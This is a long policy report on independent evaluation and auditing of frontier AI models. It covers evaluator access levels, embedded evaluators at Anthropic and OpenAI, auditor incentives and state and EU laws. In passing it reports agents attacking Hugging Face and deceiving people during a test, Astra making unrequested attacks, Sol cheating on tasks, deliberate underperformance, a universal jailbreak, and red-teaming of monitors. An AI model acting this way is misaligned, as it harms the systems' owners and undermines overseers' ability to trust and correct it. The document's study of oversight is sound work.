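But ending outside tests would not remove the danger, because developers run similar tests themselves, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The better remedy is to make the tests safer. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing monitors that can block an agent during a run. It also asked METR to review the July incident. In October, AISI published an update on its security changes and a separate analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

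### Which tasks evaluators carried out

Of the four tasks in preventing harm, new findings and corrections count towards discovering risks, and confirmations towards verifying the developer's claims.

| Outside result | What was already public | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: agents tried to deceive real people during a test | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | New |
| AISI: Astra carried out more unrequested attacks than Sol in simulations | OpenAI described Astra as better at staying in scope | Correction, for difficult hacking tasks |
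| METR: Sol cheated too often for a robust time horizon | OpenAI had acknowledged some cheating | Confirmation, with new evidence of its extent |
| AISI: Astra has more control over its written reasoning | OpenAI had reported the same | Confirmation |
| AISI: Astra broke into a hardened simulated network | OpenAI had rated Astra Critical | Partial confirmation |
| Hong and colleagues: no measurable help to novices in the laboratory | Models had scored well on written tests | Correction downwards, for mid-2025 models |

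The evidence that independent evaluators can discover risks is good, at least for hacking, but thinner for biological weapons, where evaluators mostly rely on written tests and much of the detail is secret. Verification has worked best for measurements that an outsider can repeat, and less well for broad claims that a model is well aligned. After testing Astra, neither Apollo nor AISI felt able to confirm that it was well aligned.

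None of these evaluators decided whether a model should be released. OpenAI already had AISI's early findings when it released Astra, and it published them. The Zero Energy results for the same model came almost three months after the release. Developers may well have changed their safeguards because of what outsiders found, but they decided for themselves whether to do so.

Evaluators informed people, including some who would never see a developer's documents. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged British organisations to reassess their defences, whether or not they used OpenAI's models. It advised them to fix security flaws within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old systems they can't monitor.

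A software company building a loan agent can use AISI's results too. In the early simulations, stating more clearly what was off limits cut Astra's misbehaviour from 12% to 0.4% of samples, so the company should list the systems its agent may use and forbid the rest. Astra also sometimes treated an automated message as permission, so when no staff member is available to answer, the agent should receive a refusal rather than an invitation to use its judgement.

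## How independent are the evaluators, and what may they see?

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims only against the evidence the developer provides, and readers can trust their findings only if the evaluators were free to report them. AISI ran into the first limit with GPT-5.5, for which its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with external testers confirmed the fix, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, even though a government body with no stake in the sale had found the problem.

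### What evaluators can see of a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time.

Evaluators can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, evaluators can study all of the internals and fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

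The grade of access matters most when a model fails a test. A tester with black-box access who gets a model to break into a practice network has shown that the model can do it. If the model doesn't break in, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, had bad luck or underperformed on purpose.

Grey-box access helps evaluators detect rare answers they might otherwise miss by chance. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read its answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the right one, while an evaluator who can read its probabilities sees the 0.1% immediately. White-box access helps with refusals and deliberate underperformance, because the evaluator can train the model a little on similar tasks and see whether a hidden ability appears. If the model still fails, it is more likely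 to lack the ability, though this isn't proof.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts of access into three levels:

| Access level | What it opens | What it supports | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Basic assurance, and proof of any faults the testers find | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Better estimates of the most a model can do, and a more targeted search for weaknesses | A significant jump in capabilities |
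| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate risk assessment | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Information about how a model was trained can matter to evaluators as much as access to the model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being shut down. A model that behaves well in a shutdown test may have been trained to pass that test, and only someone with the training records can find out.

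Time is often the scarcest of the three. Before release, evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo had only three days with Astra a year later.

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues believe these phrases correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though this is their interpretation, not the European Commission's, and they expect the standards to change. If they are right, a developer could describe a few days of questions and answers as best practice.

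Developers have reason to be careful about what evaluators see. An evaluator can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design, and notes on how to get past a classifier would help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry ideas between them without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. But attackers do target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its keys to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

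### How much assurance an audit can give

Even perfect access to one model can leave out the most dangerous part of a company's work, such as the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face attack. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and the way it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

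| Assurance level | What the auditor examines | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on what the company says | Claims about that system's properties | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and risks across the company | Claims about how the company manages risk, with less reliance on its own statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
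| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, taking fewer assumptions for granted than at AAL-2 | Stronger claims about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to expose deliberate deception | The claim that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The last row shows a serious limitation. Readers most need an independent check when a developer is lying, and today's auditors can't rule out deception. A dishonest developer could give auditors a different model from the one it sells, or withhold the worst records. But deceiving an auditor working on site probably takes more people and effort than leaving a sentence out of a system card.

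An access level describes what a developer lets evaluators use when they test a model, while an assurance level describes how far readers can rely on the evaluators' conclusions. If the laboratory behind the bank's loan agent said that its model had passed an AAL-1 audit, the bank could conclude that outsiders had examined the model with the laboratory's help, but not that the laboratory runs its internal tests safely.

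Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when one stopped being true, for example if the developer replaced a safeguard. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews. This would help a bank that has filed an old system card with its impact assessment, if someone told the bank that the finding had lapsed.

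*Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among its contributors, and OpenAI chose all three organisations as assessors ten months later. Evaluators naturally think companies need more evaluation, and some would earn money from it. That is a reason to look at how outside access has worked so far, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Six days at OpenAI

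OpenAI first planned for the METR and Redwood researchers to spend two days at its offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. The work grew to six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The researchers noticed gaps in the records they had been given and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so they would have based their conclusions on less complete data if they had stopped after two days.

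Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, called the result "not exactly a complete study", partly because the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. The criticism is fair, although the investigators had already published this limitation.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by the worry that too uncomfortable a report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

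This pressure arose because the investigators knew that the next developer would be free to refuse them. It did not come from a fee, since METR takes no money from developers for such work, and OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone.

### METR inside Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early models since GPT-4. For these tests, evaluators usually receive a model shortly before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer for longer and can look at training and internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

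The negotiations were harder than one would expect from the promises. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take secrets to a rival, and one idea was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it had not asked to approve the full text of reports.

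Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

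Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. METR had weaker terms for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers and included only the non-public information that each company approved.

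The ban on sharing architecture details is understandable, because a competitor would pay a great deal for them. But studying a model's internals almost inevitably reveals something about its architecture, so the ban may leave METR with less than AL3 access to the models, even though it can read far more about the company than most evaluators can.

METR is so far the only evaluator on Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic plans two others:

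- On the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- On the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.

SecureBio is on the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, and that it keeps the right to approve what is released while it is still building a relationship with an evaluator. A trial period is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons. Until it ends, though, readers can't know whether a favourable review reflects SecureBio's findings as a whole or only the part Anthropic was willing to release. This tier therefore lacks the independence readers would expect from an outside review.

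### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower, and each is different. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, which here means a model secretly working against its developer's intentions:

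1. Training did not reward it.
2. Difficult tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

A system card can't settle how independent the evaluators are or what they may see. Apollo will receive relevant training data, unreleased models and versions saved during training. But its access is limited to the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

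OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

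One argument for this rule is that an engineer may be mistaken and a published rumour could do unfair damage. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm what is true. But the rule protects OpenAI most when the logs are missing or incomplete, which is also when an interview would be most useful.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges that this review is less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. METR also expects to test OpenAI's monitors again. In an earlier exercise, published on 22 October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

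Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which develops tools for reading a model's internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire is adding to OpenAI's expertise, which is useful but isn't an independent check.

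| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | No numbers given in press accounts |
| Duration | No end date given in press accounts | Four months | METR's first phase covers one training run |
| Systems open | Roughly those of the internal risk teams, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | Models, code and records relevant to four claims | METR: records and saved versions from the run. Transluce: approved models and documents. Goodfire: model internals |
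| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI selects | Transluce: approved researchers. Terms for the other two are less clear |
| Payment | METR accepts none | Not stated in press accounts | METR accepts none. Not stated for the others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
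| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on what employees said | Findings after redaction. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI |

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the agreements fall well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

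That last rule could matter more than the missing messages. An employee may be unwilling to report a problem if the company will find out who called. Von Arx also argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can request a document only if it has some idea that the document exists. At OpenAI in July, the staff who handled the security incident did not know what a colleague's team had seen in May. An outsider with a list of approved contacts could easily miss the same thing.

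OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

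Both sides describe the arrangement accurately. Access to selected records can be enough to test whether one training run rewarded subversion, but it isn't employee-level access and can't support a general conclusion that OpenAI manages its risks well. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the assessors credible, but he thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its commitment to embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

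NPR's story gives no reason from OpenAI for the dismissals, and the former employees' worry about evaluators isn't evidence that OpenAI dismissed them for it. Even if the dismissals had nothing to do with outside review, they could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms for their work. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR added proposals for private staff interviews, prompt publication and disclosure of any limits on access. Developers can ignore both documents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation but does not specify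 how it should work.

### When the developer chooses and pays

A developer that chooses its evaluator can pick one it expects to be lenient and drop one that turns out to be strict. If the developer also pays the evaluator, the evaluator loses income by being strict. This can affect the result even if the evaluator never lies, because it can agree to a narrower question, stop after the planned number of days or choose a milder word in the summary.

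Suppose, to use invented figures, that an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer, and that a harsh report would cut the chance of another contract from 90% to 50%. A harsh report would then cost the evaluator $400,000 on average. If there is a 10% chance that someone will discover an unduly mild report, the penalty for writing one would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh the incentive to be mild. AI evaluators face no such penalty. A damaged reputation would do them some harm, but their clients are the developers who received the mild reports.

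METR avoids part of the problem by not depending on developers' fees. Its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models). It relies instead on donors, raising commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But donors may have opinions about AI too, and an evaluator could feel pressure to find the dangers that worry them.

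METR has also published unwelcome findings. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its staff's use of the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample, imprecise questions and framing. Five months after the review, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any outside evaluator. The harsh review did not end the relationship, and it may even have made METR more useful to a company that wants people to believe its reviews.

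Developers still have power over evaluators who take no money from them, because they control access to their models. An organisation that exists to study frontier models has little to study without that access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Ownership creates another conflict. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that a developer might buy still has something to gain from that developer's good opinion. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. It isn't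 clear whether an ordinary fee would count as funding.

As remedies, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They also suggest that a public body inspect auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation. Finally, they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Researchers have tested one such payment method, though with factories instead of AI developers.

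### What happened in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

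The researchers chose about half of the factories at random and assigned each one an auditor at random, instead of letting the factory pick. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team re-measured a random sample of their readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other factories kept the old system for comparison.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (mostly dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up numbers that let their clients pass. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

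The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a factory from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

Some auditors inspected factories that had hired them and, during the same period, factories randomly assigned to them. They reported more honestly on the assigned factories, which suggests that their incentives affected how honestly they reported. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment of auditors its general rule.

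The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The invented figures for the AI evaluator help explain why the changes would work well in combination. When an auditor is assigned and paid a fixed fee, a harsh report no longer costs them $400,000, so even a modest penalty is enough to deter a false one. Re-checks create the risk of being caught. Without them, an assigned auditor has no reason to lie for the client but also little reason to work hard.

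### Assigning evaluators in California

A proposal that California assign evaluators to AI developers would adopt the first of Gujarat's changes, but the others would need separate provisions. The state could charge each developer a fee and pay evaluators a fixed amount from a common fund made up of those fees. It could also have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, and pay more to evaluators whose results are confirmed.

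Some results would be easier to re-check than others. A second team can give a model the same hacking tasks and see whether it completes about as many, much as the Gujarat team could measure the same chimney again. It would struggle to re-check a judgement that a model is well aligned. Even with numerical results, two honest evaluators could report very different figures. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

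Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure dust, but few organisations can test whether a frontier model would evade its monitors. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If only two organisations were qualified for a task, a developer would still have an even chance of getting the one it preferred. A rule against working at two developers at once, which the companies discussed as a way to protect their secrets, would shrink the pool further. Accreditation could help the pool grow, although a state that accredits people too quickly may end up with evaluators who are independent but not very good.

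Developers will object that they can't choose whom to trust with their most sensitive information. The objection has some force, and each re-check would give another organisation access to that information. The state could let a developer reject an evaluator for a specific reason, such as poor security or work for a competitor, but not pick the replacement. It could also require re-checkers to work on the developer's premises.

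Assigning evaluators to developers wouldn't fix the access problem either. If a factory in Gujarat had chosen which chimneys its auditor measured, even an honest auditor could have missed the dirty one. An assigned evaluator would need a right of access to the relevant models, records and staff. Otherwise, the developer could control the result by controlling what the evaluator sees.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could order a polluting factory to close. The factories probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. An AI developer would have the same reason to respond to a bad report only if somebody had the authority to act on it.

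## Which laws require independent review, and which accept disclosure?

No US law in force in late 2026 requires an outsider to review a frontier model before its release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act as generally requiring developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028. Stronger duties have only been proposed, and the federal government's arrangements are voluntary.

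### Laws that accept the developer's own assessment

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act lets the software company in the loan example assess its own agent, a procedure called internal control, so no outsider has to look at the agent before a bank buys it. The company checks its quality management and technical documentation against the act's requirements and confirms that it built the agent as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the agent in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and national authorities can ask for the documentation.

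The same procedure covers most of the act's high-risk uses, including hiring and education. Developers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, can use internal control only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has approved. AI inside some products, including many medical devices, also needs a notified body's approval because the product itself requires it. If the notified body refuses, the developer can't sell the system.

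The EU therefore already has a form of independent review that can stop a sale, but it doesn't cover the loan agent. The European Commission can extend this review to other high-risk uses without a new act of parliament. For lending and hiring, even self-assessment doesn't become compulsory until 2 December 2027.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require developers to use outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 left the audits out, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

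Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, take a more favorable view after SB 53's first year. They write that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

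Much still depends on which companies California officials decide the policy should cover, how detailed they require safety frameworks to be, and how they sort incident reports so that the serious ones get attention. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state also needs more capable evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. They call the law a critical first step and say that more should follow.

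The two assessments are compatible because California's officials may investigate a developer's claims, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to do so regularly. One member of the Carnegie writing group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works for Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, now works for OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before they moved.

### Does New York require an audit?

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears not to require an independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the bill originally required large developers to hire auditors and report to the attorney general every year, but the final version did not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audit that state's most significant departure from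 the California and New York laws. Capitol News Illinois appears to be mistaken in reporting that the RAISE Act requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has section headings for transparency, reporting and developer disclosure, but none for audits. The legislature replaced the act's original text in 2026, so older summaries may be out of date.

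The act does require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, so in the loan example this duty would fall on the laboratory, not the software company.

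### The EU's rule for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The article does not specify who must carry out the tests, and the act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing.

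The requirement for independent testing comes from the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties. Those that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions.

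The first exception applies when the new model is at least about as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that the developer has good grounds to consider safe. To rely on it, the developer must meet three conditions:

- It has found no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
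- It knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

The second exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example through a public call. It may then proceed, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception's condition is strict enough to stop a developer from dismissing an unfavorable score. GPT-6 Astra could not have used the exception for hacking risk, because it did much better than its predecessor. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a closer case, because it beat the larger Mythos 5.1 in one part of the RNA test. If that test counted as a relevant benchmark and the margin was more than negligible, Anthropic would need either an outside evaluator for biological risk or a different reference model.

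The second exception is looser. Few organisations can test frontier models, and those that can are busy, so a developer may search in good faith and still not find an evaluator. The exception will become easier to use as more developers compete for the same evaluators, unless governments or donors fund more evaluators.

A signatory that relies on either exception must justify doing so in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office also receives any outside evaluators' reports, while the public gets at most a summary. The signatory must assess the model's risks before release, but doesn't need approval from the evaluators or the AI Office. The Commission can later evaluate a model itself, and can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

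### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party once a year to audit its compliance with the act's main section.

That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The section also requires a transparency report with each new model, much like California's, and bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer followed its framework, and can also check whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were materially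 false.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. If SB 315 had applied to Astra, an auditor could have asked to read the full safeguards report that OpenAI only summarised. The developer can insist that the auditor read such documents on the developer's premises and take no notes. The act doesn't mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that either is necessary, but may not need to run the model to check compliance with written procedures.

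The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what it shows them too, so they may learn no more than the public does unless they obtain the full text by other means.

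A bad audit does not stop the developer from releasing models. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer failed to follow its framework or never hired an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

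Illinois also requires large developers to send its emergency agency, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This requirement could cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the developer writes the summary, and the public can't obtain it under the state's freedom of information law.

From 1 January 2027, the act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This is the act's only precondition for operating. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do.

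### Why a yearly audit is not a review of each model

A developer covered by Illinois's AI safety law must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, but it writes that report itself, and the audit may not begin until months later. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that the law forces the largest AI companies to prove their systems are safe before the public gets them.

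An annual auditor would often be examining decisions about models that customers no longer use. If an auditor finishes an audit in January 2029 and the laboratory releases a new model in February, the next audit could end in January 2030, and the public might wait another month for the redacted report. By then the model would have been in use for about a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by the start of December AISI had published results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

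The two kinds of review also check different things. An auditor working under the Illinois act could have confirmed that OpenAI ran the tests its framework promised for Astra, compared the scores with its thresholds and sent the results to its Safety Advisory Group. The auditor would have had no reason to repeat the simulations in which AISI found Astra making attacks no one had requested. The software company in the loan example could learn from the audit that the laboratory follows its procedures, but not whether the newest model obeys instructions hidden in a payslip.

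A developer can also pass an audit with a weak framework. The act requires developers to describe their danger thresholds but doesn't set a minimum level of caution. If Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons again after 2028, it would have to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, and the auditor would then assess the company against the new wording.

But an audit of practices can find problems that a test of the model would miss. An auditor who examined OpenAI's internal controls before the Hugging Face attack might have noticed that on-call staff could let a test continue after an alert without explaining why. Testers who had GPT-5.6 Sol for a week before its release could not have discovered this.

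### Auditors without a duty to audit

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to use them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq describes as the country's first regulatory framework for AI auditors.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An outside team that only tests whether a model can break into a network may therefore not need to register.

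Registered auditors can't examine their own earlier work or accept a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject while at the developer within the past 12 months. Auditors must state the audit's limitations in their reports and keep their records for at least ten years. The agency can remove auditors from the registry if they break the rules. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry.

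SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). IVOs must report to the state each year on their methods and any funding that bears on their independence.

SB 813 also affects liability. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning is unclear. On the most natural reading, a court may treat the audit as evidence that the developer took care, but a clean report does not end the case. An audit could also count against a developer that didn't fix a fault the auditor had warned of, because the developer could no longer claim that it didn't know.

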